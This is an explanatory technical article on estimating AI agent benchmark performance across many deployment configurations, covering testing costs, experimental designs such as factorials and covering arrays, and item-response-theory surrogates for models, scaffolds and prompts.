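# Amortised Evaluation of AI Systems Across Many Deployment Configurations

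## Why every configuration cannot be tested

Amortised evaluation estimates how an AI system performs in many deployment configurations by testing only some of them. A deployment configuration is the combination of model, surrounding software, tools, prompts, permissions and computing budget with which a system runs. Evaluators run a benchmark on a sample of configurations (each run is a direct test), then fit a surrogate, a predictor that takes little compute, to the results and use it to estimate performance in the rest. The term "amortised" comes from accounting. Evaluators build the surrogate once, and that effort is spread over every configuration it later estimates.

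Published scores usually appear beside a model's name alone, but each score belongs to a configuration.

### One coding agent and its settings

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and change requests from twelve open-source Python projects. An agent receives the code and a report, edits the code, and passes if the project's tests then succeed. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, documents its own runs on a page also titled *SWE-bench Verified*, which specifies one such agent almost completely. The configuration with GPT-5 as the model is as follows.

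| Setting | Level in Epoch AI's runs |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 |
| Scaffold | A simple loop: the model takes one action, sees the output, and gets a reminder of its remaining budget |
| Tools | A shell for commands, a text editor, a tool for applying patches |
| Prompt | The bug report, the repository, the budget and the tools, with an instruction not to modify the tests |
| Permissions | A bare Linux container without network access |
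| Budget | 2 million uncached tokens and 20 million cached token reads |

The scaffold, which many papers call the "harness", is the software that gives a model its tools, manages its context and controls when it retries or stops. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Each row of the table is a setting, and a setting's possible values are its levels.

Commercial coding agents expose the same settings to their users. OpenAI's *Config basics* lists three web search settings for its coding agent, Codex: cached results, live results or none. OpenAI also documents settings for reasoning effort, when the agent must ask before running a command, and how much of the file system and network it may access. Anthropic's *CLI reference* for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists flags that control which tools are available, which of them run without asking, and what text is added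 to subordinate agents' system prompts.

### How far results move

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moves SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. These are percentage points, because The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch's chart as covering three scaffolds, with scores from roughly 55 to 72 percent. Older models showed gaps of similar size. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that Claude 3.7 scored 62.3% without a custom scaffold and 70.2% with one, while GPT-4o scored 23% in one public scaffold and 33.2% in another. They also compare their own 33% for DeepSeek R1 with the 57.6% that DeepSeek reported using a different scaffold. This last comparison is weaker evidence because different organisations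 measured the two scores, and some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch's scaffold at all.

A scaffold that helps one model may not help another. Crossed experiments test this by running the same models through several scaffolds, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that on some benchmarks the scaffold can change which models look best.

A larger budget does not always raise the score either. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks and found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in the majority of runs. An evaluator who tests only the largest budget may therefore miss the best score.

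Even the choice of company serving a model can affect its score. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The Decoder, reading from Epoch's chart, reports that GLM-4.6's scores ranged from around 80% to below 40%. Rate limits, truncated answers, and token limits lower than the provider advertised caused much of this spread. Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, which it does not normally do on its public leaderboard. The spread therefore overstates differences in the models as served, though a customer of an unreliable provider would experience the same failures.

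Some settings hardly affect scores. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling temperature for one model on the same 198 questions, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But an evaluator does not know beforehand which settings these are, and changing several at once does not separate their effects. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together and re-ran key models. Scores rose significantly, but comparing the old and new totals does not show how much each change contributed.

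### The count and the bill

Consider a company choosing among 5 models, 4 scaffolds, 3 system prompts and 3 budgets, with 6 tools that it can each switch on or off. The tools alone allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The total is

5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 11,520 configurations.

One pass over the benchmark costs $400, so testing every configuration would cost about $4.6 million. Some combinations make no sense, such as a coding agent with neither a shell nor an editor, but even if the company discarded half of the configurations, testing the rest would cost $2.3 million. Another on/off setting would double the number of configurations, and another model would add 2,304, which would cost about $920,000 to test.

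The $400 figure is mid-range for an earlier generation of agents. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) gives $350 to $500 for an average SWE-bench Verified run, a range it credits to the benchmark's creators. Frontier models now cost more. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026) reports prices collected in June 2026 for three of them in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, of $715, $760 and $935 per pass. At those prices the full set would cost between $8.2 million and $10.8 million. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of a run had stayed roughly constant, although the price for some models had reached thousands of dollars.

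Some benchmarks cost far more. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, introducing a paper on trends in agent evaluation, report that several agents each cost tens of thousands of dollars to evaluate on ExploitBench. At $20,000 a run, testing 11,520 configurations would cost about $230 million.

Time is a limit as well as money. Testing the full set would require 5.76 million attempts at individual tasks. Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, and built software to spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines so that it would take hours instead of weeks. Developers also keep changing models, prompts and agent designs, and each change may require another full run that uses hundreds of millions of tokens, as Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*.

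Several groups have made each run cheaper. Shi and colleagues stop an attempt once a classifier is confident of its outcome, which removes 13% to 26% of the agents' steps. Ayyad and colleagues use records of the agent's behaviour on earlier runs to choose a tenth of the tasks, which cuts token use by about 90% with a median error below 5%. These methods lower the cost per configuration but leave 11,520 configurations to run, which would cost $460,800 even at $40 each.

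### What a surrogate is made of

A surrogate replaces the run with a calculation. Suppose the company tests 200 of its configurations and fits a regression to the scores. The regression can then estimate the score of an untested configuration at, say, 61% in a fraction of a second.

The regression takes numbers as input, so each configuration is described by a list of numbers, called its encoding. A simple encoding has one column for each of the five models, with 1 for the model in use and 0 for the others, so the second model is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The scaffolds take four more columns, the prompts three and the tools six. The budget can be a single number, such as the base-10 logarithm of the token limit, which is 6.3 for 2 million tokens. This encoding describes each of the 11,520 configurations with 19 numbers.

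Most surrogates for success and failure work on the log-odds scale. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A success rate of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and a rate of 75% has odds of 3 and log-odds of 1.10. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so adding to them never produces an impossible success rate, whereas adding ten percentage points to a success rate of 95% would give 105%.

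An additive model is a surrogate in which each component contributes a fixed amount, whatever it is combined with. Suppose model A solves 50% of tasks in scaffold X and 60% in scaffold Y, and model B solves 75% in scaffold X. Going from X to Y multiplies A's odds of solving a task by 1.5, from 1 to 1.5. An additive model on the log-odds scale applies the same factor to B, raising its odds from 3 to 4.5. From these three results, and without a test of B in Y, it predicts that B would solve 82% of tasks there.

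Suppose a direct test of B in Y gives 70%. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85, but the predicted value was 1.50. The shortfall, about 0.66 before rounding, is the interaction, the part of a result that depends on the particular combination rather than on its individual components. If interactions are small across the whole set, a few hundred tests can replace thousands. If they are large, the additive model will make wrong predictions with high confidence for combinations that nobody has tested.

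### Earlier uses of the idea

Software engineers faced the same problem with databases, compilers and video encoders, which can have dozens of options and more combinations than anyone could time. They measured a sample of configurations and fitted performance models with a term for each option and further terms for pairs of options that affect each other. Researchers who tune machine-learning systems did something similar with surrogate benchmarks. Training a network for every candidate learning rate and layer size is slow, so they recorded many training runs, fitted a predictor to them, and compared tuning methods by having them query the predictor instead of training networks. Both fields had an easier problem in some respects. A program's options stay fixed between releases and its running time is fairly steady, whereas an AI agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next,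 and new models and scaffolds keep arriving.

### What to predict

Before building a surrogate, the evaluator has to decide what it should predict. The usual target is the mean score over a benchmark, but a developer who cares about one kind of work may want the probability of success on a single task instead. Ge and colleagues predict the log-odds of success on a task by adding the model's ability to the scaffold's ability and subtracting the task's difficulty. For example, a model with ability 1.0 in a scaffold with ability 0.5 has log-odds of −0.5 on a task of difficulty 2.0, which is a 38% chance of success.

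A buyer choosing between products may need only their ranking, which is often easier to predict than their scores. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tried to predict full benchmark results from small subsets of tasks, across eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. When the scaffolds changed, predictions of scores got worse while predictions of the ranking held up. If a surrogate predicts 62%, 58% and 51% for three configurations that actually score 52%, 48% and 41%, its ranking is correct even though every predicted score is ten points too high.

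That surrogate would be useless to a company that requires at least 50% before it deploys, because it passes all three configurations when only one should pass. In such a case, the quantity to estimate is the probability of crossing the threshold, which depends on the surrogate's uncertainty as much as on its estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, a predicted 58% with a typical error of 5 points has about a 95% chance of exceeding 50%. With a typical error of 10 points, the chance falls to 79%.

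The worst case across all configurations is the hardest to estimate, and it matters most for safety results. A surrogate that is accurate on average can still miss the one combination of prompt and tools that fails badly, because the tests it was trained on may not include a rare failure.

### When a surrogate pays

Let F be the cost of building the surrogate, c the cost of a direct test, and c′ the cost of spot checks per predicted configuration. Testing N configurations directly costs N × c. Predicting them costs F + N × c′. The two are equal at the break-even number

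N* = F / (c − c′),

and the surrogate saves money on any larger number. If the checks cost as much as a direct test, it never does.

With 200 training runs at $400 each, F is $80,000. Spot checks cost $40 per configuration, equivalent to one full direct test for every ten predictions. Each prediction therefore saves $360, and N* is about 222. F should also include staff time, and another $20,000 for setting up the work raises N* to 278.

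*Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same formula for neural networks that stand in for physics simulations. The formula gives a lower limit that also applies to evaluation. If each training example takes at least as much compute as the run it replaces, the surrogate must answer more queries than it had training examples before it saves any compute. In the paper's measurements, the break-even number of queries was at least thirty times the number of training examples, because training the networks made up about 97% of the initial compute. In evaluation, an additive model with a few dozen coefficients takes seconds to fit, so the direct tests make up most of F and the break-even number can be close to the lower limit.

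The limit assumes that the training runs have no other use, but often the evaluator wanted those 200 results anyway. The evaluator would then have spent the $80,000 on direct testing regardless, so the surrogate saves money from the first additional configuration.

For all 11,520 configurations, the 200 runs and the checks on the other 11,320 cost $532,800, about 12% of the price of testing everything. Running every configuration on a tenth of the tasks, with no surrogate, costs less, at $460,800. But fifty randomly chosen tasks give a score with a standard error of about 7 points, compared with about 2 for all 500, so many of the differences between scaffolds become hard to detect. A surrogate with $40 of checks per prediction has to be more precise than the fifty-task score to justify its higher price. With one full test per hundred predictions, the checks cost $4 each and the total falls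 to about $125,000, but the evaluator then relies far more on the surrogate's accuracy.

The formula leaves out the cost of wrong predictions. Suppose relying on the surrogate adds a 1% chance per configuration of a mistake that costs $50,000, such as deploying an agent that would have failed a direct test. The expected loss is then $500 per configuration, which is more than the $360 saved, so the surrogate is not worth building, however many configurations there are.

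## Choosing which configurations to run

The company's choice of which 200 configurations to test limits what its surrogate can learn about the other 11,320. If memory is on in every run that has web search and off in every other run, no regression can separate the effects of the two features. Statisticians call a plan for choosing the runs a design.

The designs are easier to compare on a smaller example, with one model in one scaffold and six on/off settings: web search (A), memory (B), a planning prompt (C), self-review (D), a large token budget (E) and subagents (F). These settings give 2⁶ = 64 configurations. They form 15 pairs, each with four combinations of values, for a total of 60 pairwise combinations. A run is one pass over the benchmark with one configuration.

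### One setting at a time

The evaluator runs a baseline with everything off, then switches on each setting alone. These seven runs give one estimate per setting. No two settings are on together, so the results can't show how settings interact.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32 subsets of five agent components, so we can see what this design would have missed. The agent used Llama-3.1-8B and was tested on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure word overlap with the correct answer. With tools alone, the agent scored 0.284. Adding structured reasoning lowered the score to 0.217, and adding reflection instead lowered it to 0.212. Subtracting both losses from 0.284 gives a predicted score of 0.145 for an agent with both additions, but Liu measured 0.271.

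Those figures come from a single random seed. Over ten seeds, the prediction is 0.175 and the measured score is 0.220, so the gap shrinks from 0.126 to 0.045. The smaller gap is still about two standard errors if the four averages are independent, but the interaction looked nearly three times as large with the single seed.

The design also uses its runs poorly. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 7.1.

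### Random sampling

A random sample gives every configuration the same chance of selection. It provides an unbiased estimate of the average score, works with any number of levels, and doesn't require guessing which settings matter.

Random sampling covers combinations of settings unevenly. Six configurations drawn at random from the 64 will miss about ten of the 60 pairs of settings on average. A larger sample can still miss larger combinations. The company's 11,520 configurations include 60 combinations of model, scaffold and prompt, and a random sample of 200 will probably miss about two of them.

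Evaluators often start with results from tests that weren't planned as a set, and they can count the combinations of settings those tests cover. The US standards institute NIST did this for the tests of a software system with 82 variables. For 82% of the pairs of variables, the tests already included every combination of values.

### Full factorial

A full factorial design runs all 64 configurations. To estimate the effect of memory, the evaluator compares the 32 runs with memory to the 32 without it. The same 64 results can be reused to estimate the effect of every other setting. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, each estimated effect has a standard error of 1.25 points. The design can also estimate all 15 pairwise interactions and the 42 interactions among three or more settings.

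Researchers use full factorials on agents with few components because the number of runs grows so quickly. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) covers all eight combinations of three tools for an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a formal proof language. For the combination with no tools, it reuses a single-attempt baseline on the grounds that an agent loop without tools reduces to ordinary text generation, so the comparison assumes that the loop itself has no effect.

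Even a complete set of runs may be too noisy to measure every interaction. Liu fitted an additive model with 6 coefficients to the 32 average scores, and then a model with 16 coefficients that included every pairwise interaction. When predicting each configuration's score from the other 31, the additive model explained 87% of the variance and the larger model only 75%. Much of the additive model's success probably comes from tool use, since configurations with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043.

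### Fractional factorial

A fractional factorial runs a carefully chosen part of the full set. For a quarter of the 64, the evaluator takes all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, then sets the other two by rule:

- E is on when one or three of A, B and C are on.
- F is on when one or three of B, C and D are on.

Each setting is on in eight runs and off in eight, and each of the 60 pairwise combinations occurs four times. An effect estimated from these runs has a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 7.1 when settings are changed one at a time. The evaluator would need 56 runs to match that precision by repeating the seven one-at-a-time runs equally often.

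Designs with such equal counts are called orthogonal arrays (*Orthogonal Arrays*, 2025). *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) states that when two-level settings in these designs are coded as −1 for off and +1 for on, the columns for different settings are uncorrelated. Changing the estimate for memory therefore does not change the estimate for web search.

The saving has a price. Multiply the coded columns for web search and memory, and the result is identical, in all 16 runs, to the product of the columns for the planning prompt and the large budget. If web search and memory help each other, the results look exactly as they would if the planning prompt and the large budget did. The 15 pairwise interactions fall into seven such groups:

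AB = CE, AC = BE, AD = EF, AF = DE, BD = CF, BF = CD, AE = BC = DF.

The evaluator can estimate each group's total but not its members. If one total is large, a few extra runs can separate them.

JMP's *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a guide from a statistical software maker, grades designs by "resolution". The 16-run design has resolution IV, so no single effect is mixed with another single effect or with a pairwise interaction. Single effects are still mixed with three-way interactions, which the evaluator has to assume are small. Halving the design again to eight runs gives resolution III, where an apparent benefit of memory might come from an interaction between two other settings.

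### Covering arrays

A covering array includes every combination of values for every pair of settings at least once. Six runs are enough for the example:

| Run | A: web search | B: memory | C: planning | D: self-review | E: large budget | F: subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | on | off | off | on |
| 3 | on | on | off | on | off | off |
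| 4 | on | off | on | off | on | off |
| 5 | off | on | off | on | on | on |
| 6 | off | off | on | on | on | on |

Run 1 has every setting off. Each setting is on in three of the other five runs, and no two settings share the same three. Any two sets of three runs out of five overlap, so each pair of settings is on together in at least one run. Because the sets differ, each setting in a pair is also on in some run where the other is off. There are ten ways to choose three runs from five, so six runs would cover up to ten settings. *FairSense* (2025), which samples configurations of machine-learning systems for simulation, cites an array of 12 runs for ten on/off settings, twice the minimum.

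Suppose run 2 crashes and the other five succeed. Run 2 contains 15 pairs of values, and nine also occur in successful runs. If a single pair always causes the crash, it must be one of the other six, such as web search with subagents. An evaluator can find it with a few more runs.

The same table is poorly suited to estimating effects, because it does not include each combination equally often. Two of the three runs with self-review have the large budget, but only one of the three runs without self-review does. If the large budget adds 12 points and self-review adds nothing, comparing averages would still make self-review appear to add 4 points. A regression cannot correct this, because an additive model of six settings has seven coefficients, counting the baseline, and six results are too few to determine them all.

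Covering arrays come from software testing, where JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays* (2026) describes runs as typically deterministic and repeats as wasteful. Agents are not deterministic, so a single run can miss a failure. If a pair of settings makes an agent delete the wrong file in 2% of attempts, there is a 36% chance that the failure won't appear in 50 attempts. About 150 attempts would reduce that chance to 5%.

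For the company's larger problem, an array needs at least 20 runs because it must pair each of the 5 models with each of the 4 scaffolds. This minimum depends on how the evaluator divides a configuration into settings, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for tests of visual question answering. If the company treated its 64 tool combinations as the levels of one setting, the array would have to pair every model with every combination, which would take at least 320 runs.

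Finding the smallest array under realistic constraints is computationally hard. *SeqTG* (2026) measured two common generators on 100 random problems and found that covering the last 10% of pairs took about 40% of the tests. An evaluator with little money could skip the least important pairs and save much of the cost.

Most published uses with language models vary the input or the prompt rather than the whole agent. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* reorders the answers to multiple-choice questions. *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (2024) comes closer, using a small set of benchmarks that covers chosen interactions among prompt types, inputs and generation parameters. *AgentAssay* (2026) concerns agents, but it measures coverage separately for tools, models and three other dimensions, so a test suite could score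 100% for both tools and models even if each tool had run with only one model.

### Adaptive selection

The designs described so far choose every configuration before the first run. An adaptive method fits a surrogate to the first results, uses it to choose the next configuration, and refits it after each run.

Which configuration comes next depends on the aim. Suppose the surrogate predicts 61% for one configuration with a standard error of 2 points, and 58% for another with a standard error of 6. A search for the best score might add one standard error to each prediction, get 63% and 64%, and run the second. It would ignore an uncertain configuration predicted at 30%, although an evaluator who wants good estimates everywhere should test that one too. (Similar rules can choose tasks for a new agent, or direct tests to correct an estimate.)

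Software engineers have long tuned databases and compilers this way. In *Evaluating Useful Surrogate Models for Configuration Tuning Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Liang and Chen (2025) report that the surrogate's accuracy agreed with the quality of the tuning result in at most 20% of cases when the tuner refitted the surrogate after each measurement, and in at most 45% when the surrogate was fixed. They explain that a smooth surrogate with the best configuration in roughly the right place can guide a search well even if its predictions are inaccurate, while a more accurate but rugged one may trap the search at a configuration that is good but not the best.

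The runs a company used to tune its agent may therefore not train a good surrogate for all 11,520 configurations, because they cluster around high scores and may provide little information about the rest. Adaptive selection is also slow when every run takes hours, though an evaluator can choose several configurations at each step.

### Combinations that cannot run

Some configurations are impossible. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small software example with 36 combinations, 34 of which satisfy the constraints. In the agent example, suppose subagents work only with the large budget. This rule excludes 16 of the 64 configurations, and run 2 of the covering array breaks it.

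Deleting run 2 would also lose five feasible pairs that appear in no other run, including memory with the planning prompt. Switching on the large budget in run 2 keeps four of them, and a seventh run can cover the fifth, the planning prompt with a small budget. Users of JMP's covering-array tool can avoid these repairs by excluding infeasible combinations before the tool builds the array.

To estimate effects, the evaluator can merge the budget and subagent settings into one setting with three levels: small budget, large budget, and large budget with subagents. Together with the four on/off settings, this gives 48 combinations, which are exactly the feasible configurations. *Orthogonal Arrays* includes a balanced 12-run design for four two-level settings and one three-level setting. Like the eight-run fraction, this design can mix the effect of a single setting with interactions between pairs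 of settings.

Another constraint limits how many components can be on at once, for example because long prompts reduce accuracy. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) explains that ordinary fractional factorials do not apply in this case. It presents a method that makes each component, and each pair of components, appear as close to equally often as possible, and tests it on prompt components for Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose there are 12 components and each prompt uses three of them, which allows 220 prompts. Sixteen runs can include every component four times, but with three pairs per run they cover at most 48 of the 66 pairs, so the design can screen for useful components but cannot examine every interaction.

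Evaluators should keep infeasible configurations separate from failed ones. They should record a zero when a supported combination crashes, but leave the score blank when the software does not allow the combination, because a zero there would distort the estimated effects of its components.

### Connecting models and scaffolds

Suppose an evaluator runs Claude only in Claude Code and GPT only in Codex, and the scores are 70% and 64%. The six-point difference could come entirely from the models, or GPT could be the better model by 4 points and Claude Code the better scaffold by 10. Both explanations fit the scores, and repeating the same two runs any number of times would not show which is correct.

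A shared scaffold can separate the effects of model and scaffold. Suppose both models also run in OpenHands, where Claude scores 62% and GPT 60%. If effects add up in percentage points, Claude is 2 points better than GPT, Claude Code is 8 points better than OpenHands, and Codex is 4 points better than OpenHands. The additive model predicts 66% for Claude in Codex. In a diagram with a point for each model and each scaffold and a line for each run, the four runs form one connected network, while the first two runs alone form two separate pieces.

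Four results are just enough to determine the four coefficients of this additive model, so they cannot test whether the effects are additive. The evaluator needs a fifth run, such as Claude in Codex, to test that.

Public results often lack these links. Shi and colleagues collected SWE-bench Verified records for 16 models, but every model ran in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so the records can't be used to estimate scaffold effects. Their TerminalBench records are more useful because they include Claude Opus 4.5 running in three scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenHands and Terminus-2.

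A buyer choosing between two finished products may not need the links. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, distinguish comparisons of models, which need the same scaffold and conditions, from comparisons of complete systems, where each supplier may optimise everything. They also point out that models can be handled differently even under a nominally shared scaffold. For example, the serving software vLLM often uses a different parser for each model to turn its output into tool calls, so a model with a poor parser may score badly for reasons unrelated to its ability.

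### Dividing the budget

After choosing a design, the evaluator must decide how many tasks each configuration attempts and how often it repeats them. Let C be the number of configurations, T the number of tasks for each, and R the number of attempts at each task. If the configurations and tasks are random samples, and each configuration gets its own tasks, the variance of the average score is

σ²_c / C + σ²_t / (C × T) + σ²_r / (C × T × R).

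Here σ²_c is the variance between configurations, σ²_t the variance between tasks, and σ²_r the variance between repeated attempts at the same task. Suppose these are 0.01, 0.15 and 0.09, with scores between 0 and 1. At $0.80 per attempt, $6,400 buys 8,000 attempts, which the evaluator could divide as follows:

| Configurations | Tasks each | Attempts per task | Standard error of the overall average | Standard error of one configuration's score |
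|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 500 | 1 | 2.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 16 | 100 | 5 | 2.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 80 | 100 | 1 | 1.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 160 | 50 | 1 | 1.0 point | 6.9 points |

Repeats reduce the variance least. The last term of the formula depends only on the total number of attempts, so for a fixed total, adding new tasks always helps more than repeating old ones. Repeats are worthwhile when the evaluator wants to know how consistent an agent is, or when preparing a task costs much more than attempting it.

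With a fixed total number of task runs, testing more configurations makes the estimate of the overall average more precise but each individual score noisier. A surrogate can tolerate much of that noise because it estimates each coefficient from many configurations. A decision about one configuration requires running more tasks on it.

Setting up a configuration also costs money. If it costs s and each attempt costs a, the best number of tasks per configuration, with one attempt each, is

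T = √[(s / a) × (σ²_t + σ²_r) / σ²_c].

With s at $80 and a at $0.80, this gives √(100 × 24), or about 49 tasks. The $6,400 then pays for 53 configurations, and the standard error is 1.7 points. If each configuration runs all 500 tasks, the same budget pays for only 13 configurations, and the standard error rises to 2.8 points.

Evaluators should compare configurations on the same tasks, so that an unusually hard selection lowers every score. They can estimate the three variances by fitting a mixed model to data from a small pilot. A mixed model is a regression that separates variation between configurations, tasks and attempts. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, such models, if correctly specified, can quantify uncertainty more precisely than the methods evaluators commonly use.

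Liu's ten seeds show how misleading one small run can be. Tools alone beat the full set of five components by 0.056 on average, but the difference had a standard deviation of about 0.065 across seeds, and the full set won in two of the ten.

### Stopping attempts early

EarlyEval, an early-stopping method from Shi and colleagues, lets the same budget cover more configurations. It trains two classifiers, one to predict success and one to predict failure, on records of other agents' attempts at the same benchmark. After every step, the classifiers receive the text of the agent's actions, counts of edits, errors and tests, and, where available, the overlap with a reference solution. The attempt stops when either classifier's confidence passes a threshold.

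Shi and colleagues tested the method on one agent at a time, after training it on the others. On TerminalBench, they also ran one test that excluded every training record with the tested agent's model, and another that excluded every record with its scaffold.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Agents | Steps saved | Average change in an agent's score | Rank correlation with full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
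| SWE-bench Verified | 7,805 | 16 | 26.0% | 1.1 points | 0.991 |
| Toolathlon | 7,116 | 22 | 23.0% | 0.9 points | 0.994 |
| TerminalBench, new model | 6,757 | 37 | 25.4% | 2.1 points | 0.959 |
| TerminalBench, new scaffold | 6,757 | 37 | 17.7% | 2.0 points | 0.994 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the method stopped 35% of attempts and predicted 95% of their outcomes correctly. It cut input tokens by 33% and output tokens by 29%. 81% of the agents kept their exact rank. Across the three benchmarks, prediction accuracy on the stopped attempts ranged from 89% to 97%.

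The changes in score are small partly because Shi and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same results they report. For each benchmark, they recommend the lowest threshold that kept the average change within about 2 points. A new benchmark with no earlier attempts provides no training data. For published scores, Shi and colleagues advise running agents to completion.

For a surrogate, an average error of 2 points matters less than whether the error differs between configurations. On TerminalBench and Toolathlon, success predictions were unreliable or almost absent, so the rankings rely on the failure classifier alone. Its mistakes can only lower a score, because they turn successes into failures. In the test with new models, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.2 points in Claude Code but 4.6 in OpenHands. A surrogate trained on those scores would fit the 3.4-point difference as if it were a real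 advantage of Claude Code.

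## Predicting a configuration from the sum of its parts

If the company chooses its 200 direct tests well, they include every model, scaffold, prompt and tool many times but leave most of the 11,520 combinations untested. The additive model is the simplest surrogate for predicting how the untested combinations will perform. Researchers have built additive models on item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams.

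### From exams to agents

IRT gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, β. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ converts log-odds into a probability. A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is 1 higher has a 73% chance. Because the formula accounts for difficulty, examiners can compare test-takers who answered different questions.

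For AI systems, tasks take the place of questions and agents take the place of test-takers. The Rasch model still needs results from an agent before it can estimate that agent's ability. Ge and colleagues replace the single ability with a sum:

P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β_task).

They fitted this formula to public results from four coding benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest ability of the 74 models, at 3.66. The scaffold Claude Code has an ability of −0.71, and the average task in GSO, a benchmark of difficult software optimisation problems, has a difficulty of 2.91. Gemini's log-odds of solving such a task in Claude Code are 3.66 − 0.71 − 2.91 = 0.04, a 51% chance. In Simple Codex, a scaffold with an ability of 0.58, the chance is 79%. Switching from Claude Code to Simple Codex adds 1.29 to the log-odds of every model, but it raises GPT-4o's chance only from 0.2% to 0.6%, because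 GPT-4o's ability is −2.71.

The estimate of Claude Code's ability comes entirely from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of terminal tasks. The GSO prediction therefore assumes that a scaffold helps or hinders as much on GSO's tasks as on terminal tasks.

An evaluator could add terms for the prompt, each tool and the budget. Ge and colleagues estimate only the abilities of the model and the scaffold, so those estimates also include the effects of the prompt and budget used in each leaderboard entry.

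### Fitting the abilities

The evaluator starts with a table of results that contains 1 for each success, 0 for each failure, and blanks for attempts that nobody made. The fitting program looks for the abilities and difficulties that make these results most probable. It maximises the log-likelihood,

Σ [y × ln P + (1 − y) × ln(1 − P)],

where y is the result of an attempt and P is the predicted probability of success. If P is 82%, a success adds −0.20 to the total and a failure adds −1.71, so confident mistakes cost the most.

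Suppose the program starts with every value at zero, so that every P is 50%. A model that solved 70 of 100 tasks did better than the expected 50, so the program raises its ability. It keeps adjusting the values until the expected number of successes equals the actual number for every model, scaffold and task. This is a logistic regression with one column for each model, scaffold and task. With only these two settings, the company would estimate 5 + 4 + 500 = 509 values from 100,000 results.

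Only differences between the values matter. Adding 1 to every model's ability and every task's difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the program has to fix an arbitrary zero point. Another problem is that if no agent solved a task, its best-fitting difficulty is infinite. Ge and colleagues fit the formula with prior distributions, which make extreme values improbable unless the results strongly support them.

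### New combinations and new components

With five models and four scaffolds, nine abilities, one for each model and scaffold, are enough to predict all 20 combinations. The runs still have to connect all the models and scaffolds in a single network. If Claude has run only in Claude Code and GPT only in Codex, the prior alone determines the prediction for Claude in Codex.

A new component has no results, so every value of its ability fits the data equally well. The prior would give a new model roughly the average ability of the older ones, which is probably too low.

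### Many prompts for one model

An early application varied only the prompt. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much a model's score depends on the template around each question, including details such as line breaks and colons. Testing 150 templates on 100 questions requires 15,000 answers, but the paper's method, PromptEval, can estimate the scores from 200.

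PromptEval treats the template as the test-taker, so that P = σ(θ_template − β_question). It samples template-question pairs so that every template gets about the same number of questions, and every question about the same number of templates. After fitting the formula, it fills in the missing answers with predicted probabilities and averages them with the observed answers to estimate each template's score. The evaluator can then take the median of these scores, or the 5th percentile to estimate what a user with a poor prompt would get.

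With 200 answers for 150 templates, each template gets one or two questions. Its raw average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, but the formula can adjust for how hard those questions were. Still, 200 answers are too few to estimate 150 separate abilities well, so several versions of PromptEval calculate a template's ability from a description of its text. One version uses an embedding (a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text), shortened to 25 numbers.

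Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks with 100 to 259 templates and budgets of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 answers per task. They measured the average gap between the estimated scores and the true scores after sorting both from lowest to highest. Every version of the method had smaller errors than raw averages. With 200 answers, the method estimated medians accurately, in most cases using less than a hundredth of the answers needed for a full evaluation. The highest and lowest percentiles needed more answers. For 100 templates on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, accurate percentiles took about as many answers as two ordinary evaluations with a single template. When the researchers kept only a fifth of the templates, the method's advantage over raw averages shrank.

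Because both lists are sorted, this error can be small even if the method confuses one template with another. On the separate problem of choosing a prompt, PromptEval also found templates closer to the best than an existing method did.

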